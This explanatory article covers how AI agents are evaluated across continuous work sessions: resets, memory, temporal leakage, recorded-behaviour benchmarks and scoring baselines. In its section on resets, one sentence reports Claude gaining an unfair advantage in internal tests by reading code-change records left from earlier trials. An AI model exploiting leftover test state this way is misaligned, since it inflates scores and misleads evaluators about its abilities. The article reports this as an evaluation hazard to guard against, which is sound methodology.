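# Evaluating AI agents on continuous work sessions, and how memory and history change their scores

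## Work sessions, history and memory: what isolated tasks leave out

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, such as editing a file, running a program or clicking a button, and software carries them out. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. Most benchmarks consist of isolated tasks. The agent works on one self-contained problem, is scored, and starts the next with no record of the previous one.

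People at work, by contrast, keep one conversation with an agent open for hours, ask for a change, correct it, ask for another, and leave files that later requests depend on. A work session is a continuous stretch of activity, by a person or an agent, in which earlier events can affect later ones. Some session-based evaluations test whether a model can predict what a person will need or do next, while others test whether an agent can carry out work that continues from earlier in the session.

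### An agent and what it carries with it

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that do office, software and research work, divides an agent into a model and a harness. The model takes in text or images and proposes the next step. The harness is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs the tools, stores notes and handles errors. The files, applications and messages that the agent works on make up its workspace, which is outside the agent and changes as the work goes on. A benchmark score therefore measures a model and a harness together, and the same model can score differently in another harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "evaluation harness" for the software that hands out the tasks and grades the results, which is separate from the agent's own harness.

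A language model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to resend any history it needs each time. That history has to fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text or images the model can take in at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). A long session outgrows this window. Problems can start well before the limit, because models recall details less accurately as the window fills. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026) calls this effect context rot.

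Harnesses deal with this by compaction, which means summarising or trimming older history so that the rest fits. In He's narrower usage, compaction means only summarising, and trimming is called tool-result clearing. The harness clears a result by replacing an old output, such as the contents of a long file, with a short placeholder. A detail left out of a summary may be lost permanently, whereas an agent that finds a placeholder can usually open the file again, provided nobody has changed it since.

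Recent history also differs from long-term memory. Recent history is the observations and actions from the last few seconds, minutes or steps, which the harness gives directly to the model. Long-term memory is information that the system stored from earlier activity and later retrieves or summarises for the model, such as a note from March that the user prefers British spelling. Recent history can be too short to contain the relevant event, or so long that the model overlooks it. With long-term memory, the agent may never have stored the fact, may not search for it, or may retrieve an outdated version. Because the two fail in different ways, a test that supplies only one gives little evidence about the other.

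A reset wipes conversation, files, memory and environment between test items. The experiments in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) use a strict version, in which every task gets a new agent session and a clean workspace, with no transcript, files, code or running programs from earlier tasks. A looser version opens a new conversation but leaves the agent's notes in place. How much an evaluator has to remove depends on where the experience is stored. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that deleting a database of notes is not enough for systems that learn by updating the model's own parameters. Developers also use the term "context reset" for a step in the middle of a single job, when the harness clears the context window and a new agent continues from a handoff note. Anthropic uses that technique to keep long jobs going, which is nearly the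 opposite of the purpose of a reset between test items.

### "Fix the table" on the thirtieth turn

Suppose a researcher has been writing a paper with an agent since the morning. On turn 6 they settled on medians instead of means, because two faulty runs had distorted the averages. On turn 14 they dropped a mislabeled dataset. On turn 22 the agent reran the experiments and saved the numbers as results_v3.csv, in a folder that still contains an older file named results_final.csv. On turn 29 the researcher compiled the paper and saw that the last column of the second table ran off the page. On turn 30 the researcher wrote only "fix the table".

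The three-word request is clear enough within the session, but a newcomer who sees only those words won't know about the medians or the dropped dataset. An agent that rebuilds the table from the raw data may well bring back both the means and the bad labels. An isolated test can also lose the state of the files. If the test author tidies the folder first, the agent no longer has to choose between results_v3.csv and results_final.csv, a choice that a careless agent would get wrong. The request is also separated from what prompted it, which was a page with a column hanging over the margin. That page is part of the pre-action context, the evaluators' term for what the user or agent saw and did before the scored moment. Without that page, "fix" could refer to the width, the numbers, the caption or another table altogether.

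A test author can fix the request by spelling everything out, telling the agent to narrow the second table to fit the page, keep the medians from results_v3.csv and leave out the mislabelled dataset. The task is then fair and easy to grade, but it no longer tests whether the agent can work out which earlier decisions apply, because the author has already done that. Working out which decisions apply is harder than recalling them. If the researcher had gone back to means on turn 25, for example, an agent that followed turn 6 would produce the wrong table.

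The example is invented, but situations like it are common. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) built tests from researchers' own agent sessions, and had to summarise an average of 10.3 earlier requests still in effect for each task. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected coding sessions from open-source developers, also describes exchanges that typically run over several turns. The most common type of user in its data keeps to one goal and corrects the agent's output in detail along the way. These developers had opted in to public logging and were probably early adopters, so other users may behave differently.

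### Why the benchmarks of 2023 and 2024 reset

The best-known agent benchmarks of those years all treat the task as the unit. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects on GitHub. Each problem pairs the text of an issue, typically a bug report or feature request, with the codebase as it stood before the fix. The model writes a change to the code, and the project's own tests determine whether it worked. The issue text averages 195 words, but no conversation or earlier work comes with it. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses recordings of people carrying out tasks on 137 real websites, along with the saved pages. The model predicts each next action from the saved page and the previous actions in the same task. The history starts empty with every task, even though there is no live site to restore.

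Live software has to be reset after a task changes it. In the simulated websites of *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an agent that deletes a forum post changes the forum for the next task. The evaluator therefore shuts down the site and restarts it from a packaged original, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. Tasks that only read pages don't need this reset. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) runs its desktop tasks in virtual machines, simulated computers that software can return to a saved snapshot.

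Both teams accounted for history. Zhou and colleagues gave their shopping customer more than 35 past orders, spread over two years. Xie and colleagues observed that people often want help midway through a task, with programs already open or after a crash, so they opened files and arranged windows before the agent began. In both cases, however, the agent receives a state without the events that led to it. For example, it took no part in placing the past orders, and no user has rejected an earlier attempt.

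The case for resets between tasks is strong, and part of it is statistical. If an agent solves a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/n), or 2.5 percentage points for 400 tasks at a 50% success rate. If those 400 tasks are instead grouped into sessions of 20, and outcomes within a session correlate at 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The standard error then rises to about 4.3 points, and the tasks provide roughly as much information as 138 independent ones.

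Such correlations easily arise by accident. Anthropic warns that leftover files, cached data or exhausted resources can make several trials fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent. Leftovers can also raise scores. In some of the company's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes from previous trials.

Resets also make a run repeatable. Zhou and colleagues hosted their own copies of websites because live sites change their content and block automated visitors, so two systems tested months apart could get different tests. A session without resets has a similar problem. By the twentieth task, the workspace contains the results of the agent's previous nineteen, so two agents, or two runs of the same agent, no longer face the same task.

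Continuous sessions also make it harder to find the cause of a failure. If an agent deletes a calendar entry during task 3 and task 9 fails because the entry is missing, the failure is recorded under task 9, where the agent may have done nothing wrong. With isolated tasks, a developer can change one thing in the harness and rerun task 9 by itself to see whether the change helped.

Finally, isolated tasks are faster to run because they can run in parallel. Forty ten-minute tasks take ten minutes on forty machines, but six hours and forty minutes in a single session. In a single session, the agent also has a growing history to process at each step until compaction shortens it, and a crash near the end can ruin the whole run.

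All of these advantages apply to testing whether an agent can solve a given problem without any earlier history. In a session, history can help or hurt the result. It may spare the agent from exploring a codebase twice, or it may supply an assumption that no longer holds, and an isolated score doesn't show which effect is larger. Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *No Reset*, arguing that resetting discards the material that a deployed agent would go on to exploit or mishandle.

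Anthropic's guide supports both sides of the dispute by recommending that an agent under test work roughly as it does in production and that each trial start from a clean environment. For an agent whose production sessions last all day, the two recommendations are compatible only if each trial is an entire session that starts clean and isn't wiped between tasks.

### Five designs that keep the history

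Researchers have added history to their tests in several ways, which differ mainly in whose history it is and whether the later work needs it. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that datasets of isolated tasks miss what people were doing before they sought help. Their benchmark, *ProAgentBench*, has a model predict requests for assistance from recorded computer use. Lin and colleagues also use recordings, but they start the test at a moment in the session called the cut point, where an agent takes over with everything later hidden. Any test made from recordings is open to temporal leakage, in which information from after the scored moment reaches the model and inflates its score. For example, if the corrected table is still in the folder, an agent told to "fix the table" can find that file instead of making the corrections.

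In the remaining designs, the agent builds up its own history. Froger and colleagues run tasks from existing benchmarks one after another in a single session. In *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), the tasks in each series share a hidden structure that a system can discover in early tasks and exploit in later ones. *DeliverBench* (2026) uses longer projects in which new data and feedback keep arriving and the agent has to revise its own earlier deliverables. Simulated workdays extend this approach from a single project to a stream of duties.

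| Design | Question it answers | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting from recorded work (Tang and colleagues) | Can a model tell from a person's activity so far when they will need help, and with what? | Whether the help would have been any good, or welcome. The recording does not react to the model. |
| Starting from a cut point in a real project (Lin and colleagues) | Can an agent carry out a request that arose mid-project while respecting the decisions and files it inherits? | How an agent copes with a history of its own making, or how its errors build up over many requests. |
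| Running ordinary tasks without a reset (Froger and colleagues) | Does an ongoing session raise or lower success on tasks that the agent could also solve separately? | Whether an agent can use earlier work when a task requires it, since none of these tasks does. |
| Running tasks that depend on earlier sessions (*Continual Learning Bench*) | Does an agent learn something from earlier work and apply it later? | Whether carrying history along helps or hurts in ordinary work, since the tasks reward memory by construction. |
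| Simulating whole workdays or long projects (*DeliverBench*) | Can an agent keep a large body of work consistent and up to date until the end? | Which event or which piece of history caused a good or bad result. Long scenarios are also few: *DeliverBench* has 11 projects. |

An agent's score can rise during a session because the later tasks are easier, so measuring what the history contributed requires a comparison with the same agent reset before each task. Suppose an agent that keeps its history solves 60% of the first ten tasks in a session and 75% of the last ten, averaged over many runs. If the reset agent solves 60% of the first ten and 78% of the last ten, then the later tasks were easier, and the accumulated history lowered the score on them by three percentage points. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* expresses this comparison as ΔP = P(stateful) − P(reset) on a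 matched task. The sequential gap is this difference averaged over a set of tasks and stated in percentage points. It is only meaningful if everything else stays the same, so *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* matches the model, environment, time budget and grading between the two conditions.

Ordinary benchmark tasks suit this comparison well because each one makes sense without the others. When later tasks depend on earlier discoveries, the reset agent lacks something the task was designed to require, so the gap mostly measures how much the agent learned. The request "fix the table" has no fair reset condition, because the bare request is too vague to carry out and the spelled-out version is a different task.

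## Recording real work and turning it into prediction tests

To make a prediction test from recorded work, a researcher picks a moment in the recording, gives a model what came before it and compares the model's answer with what the person did next. Most of the effort goes into preparing the recording. The recording has to keep enough activity to explain the next step, and the researcher has to decide which later action counts as the right answer. Tang and colleagues did this for *ProAgentBench*, released in February 2026, starting from raw screenshots.

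### From screenshots to events

Volunteers ran a recording program called LifeTrace on Windows or Mac computers for a month. The program took one screenshot per second and logged the time, the active application and its window title. Participants could pause the recording, leave the study or have their data deleted.

An hour of recording produces 3,600 images, most of them nearly the same, so LifeTrace divides the stream into events. An event is a continuous stretch in one application and window, and a new event starts when the person switches application. The recordings cover more than 500 hours and contain 28,528 events, or about a minute per event, which is much shorter than most tasks. A student who copies a number from a PDF into a spreadsheet and then goes back to the PDF has produced three events while doing one task.

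Tang and colleagues then discarded events shorter than three seconds, checked events longer than an hour for recording faults, and required at least one usable screenshot per event. They removed duplicate images by comparing hashes, short codes computed from each file's contents. Only identical files share a hash, so this deletes copies of a frozen screen but keeps two images whose clocks differ by a minute. The three-second rule can discard information useful for prediction, because a quick glance at another window may explain why someone asked for help a moment later.

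### Reviewing the recordings for privacy

Screenshots of real work contain passwords, faces, private messages and other people's names. The recorder blocked sensitive applications, such as banking and medical ones. The remaining images went through three stages of review before anyone labelled them.

In the first stage, Qwen3-VL-Plus, a model that reads both images and text, rated every screenshot as safe, moderate or high-risk, and recommended keeping, blurring or deleting it. It also wrote a short description of the scene to replace the image if it was deleted. The volunteers then reviewed the images that the model had rated safe or moderate and recommended keeping, and made the final choice for each one. This order works well for catching sensitive images that the model missed, but less well for recovering harmless images that it flagged by mistake. In the last stage, fixed rules searched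 the screenshots for patterns such as phone numbers, email addresses and identity-card numbers, and the window titles for certain keywords. If several screenshots in an event had been deleted, the rules also triggered a second review of the neighboring screenshots.

The pipeline permanently deleted high-risk images, replaced them with the scene descriptions, and deleted the original text that software had read off the screens. Tang and colleagues restrict the raw screenshots to approved researchers who sign a data agreement, and plan a public release with de-identified images and summaries. An outside group using only the public version would therefore give its models somewhat different input from that used in the original experiments.

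### Finding the moments when someone used an assistant

The test requires identifying which events involved an AI assistant, and Tang and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-Plus for this as well. For each event, the model received up to six screenshots (the first three and the last three), up to 500 characters of text from each, the application name, the window title and the event's duration. It identified whether the person was using an assistant and, if so, which one. It also wrote a summary of at most 20 words and extracted the conversation. The model relied on clues such as chat bubbles, company logos, alternating questions and answers, and window titles that named an assistant.

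It marked 7,222 events, or 25.3%, as assistant use. More than half of these were requests to look something up or explain something, while programming accounted for 8.7%. Most of the assistant events were in web browsers, but 11.3% were in file-management tools, which is surprising for conversations with an assistant. These could be people choosing files to upload, or they could be labelling mistakes.

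Tang and colleagues report an "annotation success rate" of 97.6%, verified by manually inspecting 100 randomly sampled events. Counting each of 100 events as right or wrong can't give 97.6%, so the figure probably counts several judgments per event. Even if only two of the 100 events were wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 7%, and a random sample of 100 would include only about 25 events with an assistant. Errors also affect a larger share of the rarer class. If the labeller wrongly flagged 2.4% of the roughly 21,300 events without an assistant, about 500 of the 7,222 positive labels would be false.

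The benchmark also tests the same Qwen model, which could have an advantage if its labelling mistakes resemble its prediction mistakes. It showed no obvious advantage at predicting the moment of need, where it scored 53.0% without examples or training.

### What opening an assistant stands for

The benchmark is meant to test predictions of when a person needs help, but the recording only shows when the person opened an assistant. This proxy misses times when people needed help but didn't open an assistant, and it includes times when they opened one without needing help.

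The test misses help that someone wanted but never sought. Suppose a student struggles with a spreadsheet formula for twenty minutes, gives up and types in the values by hand. A useful agent would have offered help, but the record contains no assistant event, so an agent that offered it would lose points. The same happens when the student asks a classmate or searches a forum. Someone who doesn't think assistants are useful for spreadsheets will never produce a positive label there, so the test partly measures people's existing AI habits.

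A person may also open an assistant without a new need, to reread an old answer or continue a conversation that began an hour earlier. Because events end at application switches, one question can produce several assistant events if the person moves back and forth between a chat window and a document. Choosing to ask an assistant also does not necessarily mean agreeing to be interrupted by one. The label is most useful as evidence of what the person wanted to know, since the recorded question is in their own words.

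### Asking people what they intended

Other researchers avoid this guesswork by asking users to state their intentions. *FingerTip 20K* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) recruited 95 Android users in mainland China to collect data on their own phones for a month. Whenever they had a real reason to use the phone, participants could open a recording app, write their intention in one sentence and choose the kind of place they were in, such as an office or a shopping mall. They then carried out the task in the relevant app while the recorder captured screenshots and actions. Participants could make up to 12 recordings a day, and together they produced 21,437 across 506 apps.

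Participants stated their goal before acting, so no labelling model had to infer it, but this made the record more staged. They received training, instructions not to make useless movements or go too fast, and feedback on the quality of their submissions. They also chose which moments to record. Activities such as checking a message for 20 seconds or abandoning a search halfway are probably underrepresented, because few people would stop to write a sentence about them first.

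*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used longer continuous recordings, which a smartphone manufacturer collected from 90 people in March and April 2024. While recording was on, a dialog box appeared at every switch between apps for participants to enter what they wanted to do in the current one. Everything they did until the next switch was labeled with that intention. This preserves the sequence of intentions within a session, which separate recordings lose. But the interruptions could discourage people from switching apps or lead them to write anything just to dismiss the box. The manufacturer also rewrote the answers as short, uniform task descriptions before sharing them.

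This dataset contains 72,511 intentions, of which 13,149 are real. Language models generated the other 59,362, and another model carried out the corresponding actions on simulated phones. Yan and colleagues took all their test data from the real part. Ten annotators rated the realism of examples on a five-point scale without knowing their origin. Real examples averaged 4.19, those generated from profiles of real users 3.91, and those generated from invented profiles 3.55.

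| | Tang and colleagues (*ProAgentBench*) | Yang and colleagues (*FingerTip 20K*) | Yan and colleagues (*Act2Intention*, real part) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Computer | Phone | Phone |
| What starts a new unit | A switch of application | The participant decides to record a task | A switch of app while recording is on |
| Source of the label | A model identifies assistant use from screenshots and logs | The participant writes the intention before acting | The participant answers a dialog box |
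| Effect on the person's behavior | Small, apart from knowing about the recording | Large, since each recording is a deliberate demonstration | Moderate, with a question at every switch |
| Size | 28,528 events, 7,222 with an assistant | 21,437 recordings | 13,149 intentions |
| Suitable for testing when to help | Yes, through the proxy | No | No |

The phone datasets can test whether an agent predicts what a person will want, but not whether it speaks up at the right time, because every recorded unit starts from an intention. They don't label any moments when the agent should stay silent. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave the choice of moment to future work. Their prototype shows its suggestion whenever the phone wakes up.

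### Choosing the moments when nobody asked

A test of timing needs negatives, which are moments when the correct prediction is that the person doesn't want help. A random sample would include many screens where nothing was happening, and a model could get those right just by detecting inactivity. Tang and colleagues therefore chose negatives that resemble the moments when people did open an assistant. If a student asked for help while looking at an error message, a suitable negative would be another moment when the student had a similar screen but kept working without opening the assistant.

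This makes the test harder, but it also makes the labels less reliable, because the moments that most resemble a request for help are also the most likely to be ones where the person needed help but didn't ask the AI. Suppose a student gets nearly identical error messages on two days. On Monday the student pastes the message into DeepSeek, and on Tuesday asks the person at the next desk. The first moment counts as positive and the second as negative, although the need was the same, and no model could tell them apart from the screen. Such pairs limit the achievable score, and nobody knows by how much. Researchers could estimate the limit by showing participants a sample of their own negative moments soon afterwards and asking whether they would have welcomed help.

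The selection also changes the share of positive moments from the natural one, which affects the scores that a later section explains.

### Separating people and separating time

A model should not be tested on moments that it has effectively seen in training. If a researcher split the events at random, one minute of a student's afternoon might end up in the training data and the next minute in the test data. The two would share the same document and window title, and probably the same problem. Tang and colleagues split the data by time, so that the training data comes from earlier than the test data, as it would in actual use. Yang and colleagues sorted each person's recordings by date, then drew training examples from the first 60% and test examples from the last 20%.

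Tang and colleagues also kept each user's history separate, so one person's past couldn't be used as context for another's. This is different from testing on people the model has never encountered. An agent with a month of someone's history should do better than one with no history of them, so benchmark designers need to state which situation they are testing.

The phone studies measured how well models predict the intentions of users left out of training. Yang and colleagues removed three users from the training data, and their fine-tuned model predicted 15.1% of those users' intentions, compared with 19.9% on the ordinary test set. That drop is suggestive at most, because it rests on only 126 recordings from three people. Yan and colleagues held out ten users and saw a larger effect. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, picked the right category of intention 54.2% of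 the time for familiar users and 43.6% for new ones. Without fine-tuning, the same model scored about 38% on both groups, so the new users were no harder to predict in general. Much of the gain from fine-tuning therefore applied only to users in the training data.

### How later information gets into the test

Splitting by time doesn't by itself prevent temporal leakage, because information about a later moment can be attached to an earlier one. Suppose a student switches from a spreadsheet to a browser at 14:02:10 and asks DeepSeek about a formula until 14:04. The database stores this as one event with a start time of 14:02:10 and the summary "User asks DeepSeek to fix a lookup formula". If a test for 14:02:10 includes that summary, it gives the model the answer, even though the timestamp looks correct.

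Summaries of this kind can reveal what happened after the scored moment in *ProAgentBench*, because the labelling model wrote them after seeing the last three screenshots of each event. This is a problem only for the event in progress, since earlier events had already ended by then. An event's duration carries the same risk because it is unknown until the event ends.

Window titles leak information in a less obvious way. A browser tab may be called "New chat" when it opens and "Fix lookup formula" a few seconds later, so a single title stored for the whole event may come from after the scored moment. The labelling model also used titles that name an assistant as evidence, so if such a title is in the input to the model under test, that input contains part of the label. *ProAgentBench* includes the current application and window title in its prompts, but the best model working from a prompt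 alone, with no fine-tuning or long-term memory, reached only 64.4% accuracy on timing, far below what it would score if the titles routinely revealed the answer. The titles could still contain weaker patterns that a model learns in training.

Long-term memory can also leak test data. A profile that describes someone as "often asks for help with statistics in the evening" is a fair input only if it draws on earlier evenings. Tang and colleagues' retrieval system can return only records with a timestamp before the scored moment, and they removed everything from the test period before summarising users' habits into profiles. Yan and colleagues were less strict. They derived profiles from the recorded intentions of all 90 participants, including the ten held out for testing, and then used the profiles to generate training data. The models could therefore have been trained on traces of the held-out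 users' behavior. If so, the reported drop of more than ten points for new users may understate the real drop.

Even a small amount of evidence from after the point of prediction can raise a model's score. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 the first three screenshots of the task whose purpose it had to predict. Its success rate rose by more than a third, from 7.2% to 9.9%, because the opening screens show which app the person chose. The researchers left such screenshots out of their main comparison and point out that, with them, the task is no longer one of prediction.

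Researchers can check for leakage by deleting everything after the scored moment from a copy of the raw recording, rebuilding the model's input from that copy, and comparing it with the input in the test. Any difference means that later information leaked into the test input. This check requires keeping the raw recording and the code that produced the summaries, so researchers who have only the processed data can't do it.

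### Do simulated users keep human hours?

Recording people is slow and intrusive, so many developers would rather have a language model invent the users. One way to compare the two is by timing. People tend to act in bursts, with several actions close together and then a long pause. Goh and Barabási (2008), in *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems*, found this pattern in email, phone calls, library loans and printing. Kim and Jo (2016), in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, give the usual measure, which uses the gaps between successive events:

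B = (sd − mean) / (sd + mean)

Here "mean" is the average gap and "sd" is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the gaps vary around the mean. If someone uses an assistant six times, with gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 minutes, the mean is 20/5 = 4 minutes. Four gaps are 3 minutes below the mean and one is 12 minutes above it, so the average squared deviation is (4 × 9 + 144)/5 = 36 and the standard deviation is 6. This gives B = (6 − 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.2. If all five gaps were 4 minutes, the standard deviation would be 0 and B would be −1. In a long series, events at random times give a value close to 0, and extremely bursty ones approach 1.

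The example series is lopsided but scores only 0.2, partly because it is short. Kim and Jo showed that the maximum score depends on the number of events, and with five gaps it is only 0.33. They propose a corrected measure, on which random timing scores 0 and the most extreme possible series scores 1 at any length. The example scores about 0.63 on that scale. The corrected measure is better for comparing individual users when some have five assistant events and others have five hundred.

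In the recordings of Tang and colleagues, people's use of assistants had a B of 0.787, meaning the standard deviation of the gaps was more than eight times their mean. For comparison, Tang and colleagues kept the candidate time points from the human records and had a language model decide at each one whether to use an assistant. The model's decisions had a B of 0.166, with a standard deviation only 1.4 times the mean. The human gaps also fitted a power law, in which very long gaps are rare but far more common than under random timing, whereas the model's gaps fitted the exponential curve that random timing produces.

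When people use an assistant in bursts, the time since their last use helps predict the next one. Someone who used it a minute ago is much more likely to use it again soon than someone who last used it yesterday. If the timing were random, the time since the last use would not help predict the next, so a model trained on simulated users with nearly random timing cannot learn this pattern.

The exact numbers should be read with caution. Nights and weekends create long gaps in anyone's record. *Circadian pattern and burstiness in mobile phone communication* (Jo, Karsai and colleagues, 2011) removed daily and weekly cycles from phone records and still found an excess of long gaps, so those cycles may not be the whole explanation. But pauses in the recording would also create long gaps. The model's low score may also be due to how few points it accepted, because picking only a few points from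 a bursty list makes the result look more random. If the candidate points had a B of 0.787 and independent gaps, a model that accepted 1.4% of them at random would end up with a B of about 0.17. The comparison would be more convincing with the number of points the model accepted and a random selection of the same size as a baseline.

B also doesn't depend on the order of the gaps. Rearranging the gaps in the example to 1, 16, 1, 1, 1 leaves B at 0.2. A simulator could therefore match the human value of B and still produce unrealistic days. *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (2024) describes additional measures for patterns in the sequence.

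### Training on real and synthetic examples

Tang and colleagues also tested whether real recordings make better training data than synthetic examples. They trained copies of the same models on 741 examples from their own dataset and on 741 generated with a published method. Llama-3.1-8B predicted the need for help with 57.3% accuracy before training, 62.1% after training on synthetic examples and 74.0% after training on real ones. Qwen3-VL-8B, another small open model, went from 51.7% to 54.8% with synthetic data and to 63.5% with real data. A training method that uses less compute by adjusting only a small set of added parameters gave the same ranking. Across both models and both training methods, accuracy was 8.6 to 11.9 percentage points higher with real data than with synthetic data.

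The advantage is consistent, but its cause is less certain. The real training examples came from the same recording project as the test and shared its software, labelling model and way of choosing negatives, while the synthetic examples shared none of these. Part of the advantage could therefore come from learning these users' habits or the quirks of this pipeline, including any leakage through window titles. Training on real recordings of different people, collected with different software, would help show how much of the advantage comes from the data being real.

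Comparing equal numbers of real and synthetic examples also doesn't reflect the choice developers face, because synthetic data is much cheaper to produce in bulk. Yan and colleagues compared training sets of unequal size on a related task, in which a model splits a stream of phone actions by intention and describes each intention. Training on the largest set, which was generated entirely from invented profiles, gave better results than training on the real set for finding the boundaries, but worse results for describing what the person wanted. Training on all the data together gave the best results. This suggests that a model can learn the general structure of a session from generated data and the details of what people do from real data.

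Adding real data also continues to improve predictions well beyond 741 examples. When Yang and colleagues increased their training set from 1,000 recordings to 16,000, a small model's success rate at predicting intentions rose from 9.7% to 20.3%.

### Whose work the recordings contain

*ProAgentBench* recorded mainly upper-year undergraduates and master's students, in fields such as computer science, finance, biomedicine and translation. Students set much of their own schedule, work largely in a browser and can use whichever assistant they like. An accountant at month's end or a lawyer whose employer bans outside AI tools would leave a very different record. Recruiting more volunteers would not be enough to include such workers, because many of them could not legally let a program capture their screen every second.

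The phone studies have similar gaps. Two thirds of the participants in *FingerTip 20K* were students, and the average age was 25.9. For *Act2Intention*, the manufacturer withheld participants' age, gender and technical background, so nobody outside the company can check whom the results represent. Because events from the same person resemble each other, a claim about users in general depends more on the number and variety of participants than on the number of events or screenshots.

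Privacy filtering narrows the record further, and unevenly. Blocking banking and medical applications removes whole areas where people may badly want help, such as understanding a bill or a test result. Participants also delete what embarrasses them, and Yang and colleagues asked theirs not to upload anything private. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their filters may tilt the data toward less sensitive work. An agent could score well on such data without being tested in situations where a badly timed suggestion would do the most harm.

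Filtering can also damage the examples it keeps. Suppose someone reads an upsetting email from a landlord and then asks an assistant how much notice a tenant must give. The review may delete the email and keep the question. The model must then predict a request whose cause has been removed from the pre-action context or reduced to a description such as "user reads a personal message". The deletion may also leave what looks like a pause in the person's work. Test builders can limit this damage by marking every deletion in the timeline and reporting scores separately for moments with an intact history.

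## Scoring predictions about what a user needs next

A prediction test measures whether a model can tell if a person wants help now and, if so, what help they want. Tang and colleagues score these two predictions separately. For the first, the model answers yes or no. For the second, it picks one of 16 categories of request, such as programming or translation, and drafts the question it expects the person to ask. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, an assistant might offer help just as a student gets stuck on a spreadsheet formula, but offer to translate the column headings instead of helping with the formula.

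### The measures and what a low score costs the user

Each yes-or-no prediction has one of four outcomes. A hit is a "yes" at a moment when the person opened an assistant, and a false alarm is a "yes" when they didn't. A miss is a "no" when they did, and a correct silence is a "no" when they didn't. Suppose a test has 200 moments, and the person opened an assistant at 100 of them. If a model answers "yes" 120 times and 80 of those answers are right, it has 80 hits, 40 false alarms, 20 misses and 60 correct silences.

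| Measure | Calculation | Example | What a low score means for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (hits + correct silences) / all moments | 70% | The assistant is often wrong, so the user stops trusting it |
| Precision | hits / (hits + false alarms) | 67% | Most interruptions are unwanted, and the user learns to ignore them or turns them off |
| Recall | hits / (hits + misses) | 80% | The user still has to stop working and ask |
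| F1 | 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses) | 73% | Too many interruptions, too many missed needs, or both |
| Intention accuracy | share of requests placed in the right category | – | The user gets the wrong kind of help, such as code instead of an explanation |
| Semantic similarity | cosine similarity between the predicted and actual request | – | The user has to rewrite the suggestion or throw it away |

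F1 combines precision and recall but doesn't count correct silences, so an agent that is right to stay quiet for hours doesn't raise its score by doing so. Semantic similarity relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

### What a model scores by always answering "yes"

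A model's published accuracy, precision and recall determine the base rate, which is the share of moments that are positive. If b is the base rate, misses make up b × (1 − recall) of the test, and false alarms make up b × recall × (1 − precision) / precision. Together they equal 1 − accuracy. In Tang and colleagues' results, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted without examples, had an accuracy of 64.4%, a precision of 60.8% and a recall of 81.1%. This gives b = 0.356 / (0.189 + 0.523) = 0.50. The scores of the other five models prompted this way also give a base rate of one half.

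On such a test, a program that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. The six models' F1 scores ranged from 66.1% to 69.7%, so none did much better than that program and one did worse. GPT-4o-mini behaved much like that program, with a recall of 96.2% and a precision of 52.7%. Accuracy separated the models better, ranging from 51.7% to 64.4%.

The best F1 for an untrained model without long-term memory was 71.3%, which GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 both reached when prompted to reason step by step. Their scores with that prompt imply base rates of about 55% and 56%, perhaps because some unreadable answers were left out. At those rates, always answering "yes" would score about 71% and 72%, so neither model did better than a constant answer. The Llama model that Tang and colleagues trained on real recordings did clearly better, with an F1 of 78.5%.

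Always giving the same answer can also score well on the second question. Information lookup accounts for 35.1% of recorded requests, so always choosing that category would score about 35% if the test has the same mix. Only half of the 18 combinations of model and prompting method did better, and the best reached 38.2%. Semantic similarity ranged from 0.274 to 0.305, which is hard to interpret without a comparison. A useful baseline would be the similarity between each real request and a random other request from the same person.

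Where positive moments are rarer, the baseline to beat is a program that always answers "no". At a base rate of 25.3%, it would be 74.7% accurate while never offering help. In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) found something similar on a synthetic benchmark. Three untrained models stayed silent most of the time and were about 65% accurate, but their F1 scores were only 0.12 to 0.19.

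Some researchers report such baselines. *DRACULA* (2026) tested how well five strong models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, predicted which actions users wanted a research agent to take. None of the five beat the random-guessing baseline in its chart by much. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues removed the component that decided when their assistant should speak, so that it made a suggestion at every event. F1 fell by only 3.2 points on average across 14 language models, although a user would immediately notice the extra suggestions.

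### How precision falls when needs are rare

Precision on a balanced test says little about precision in use, because the base rate is different. The calculation for DeepSeek-V3.2 starts with its false-alarm rate. Out of 1,000 moments on the balanced test, 500 are positive, and a recall of 81.1% gives about 406 hits. At a precision of 60.8%, those hits come with about 261 false alarms. The model therefore answers "yes" at 261 of the 500 negative moments, or about 52%. If recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, precision at any base rate b is:

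precision = b × recall / (b × recall + (1 − b) × false-alarm rate)

| Base rate | Hits per 1,000 moments | False alarms per 1,000 moments | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the test) | 406 | 261 | 60.8% |
| 25.3% (share of recorded events with an assistant) | 205 | 391 | 34% |
| 5% | 41 | 497 | 7.5% |

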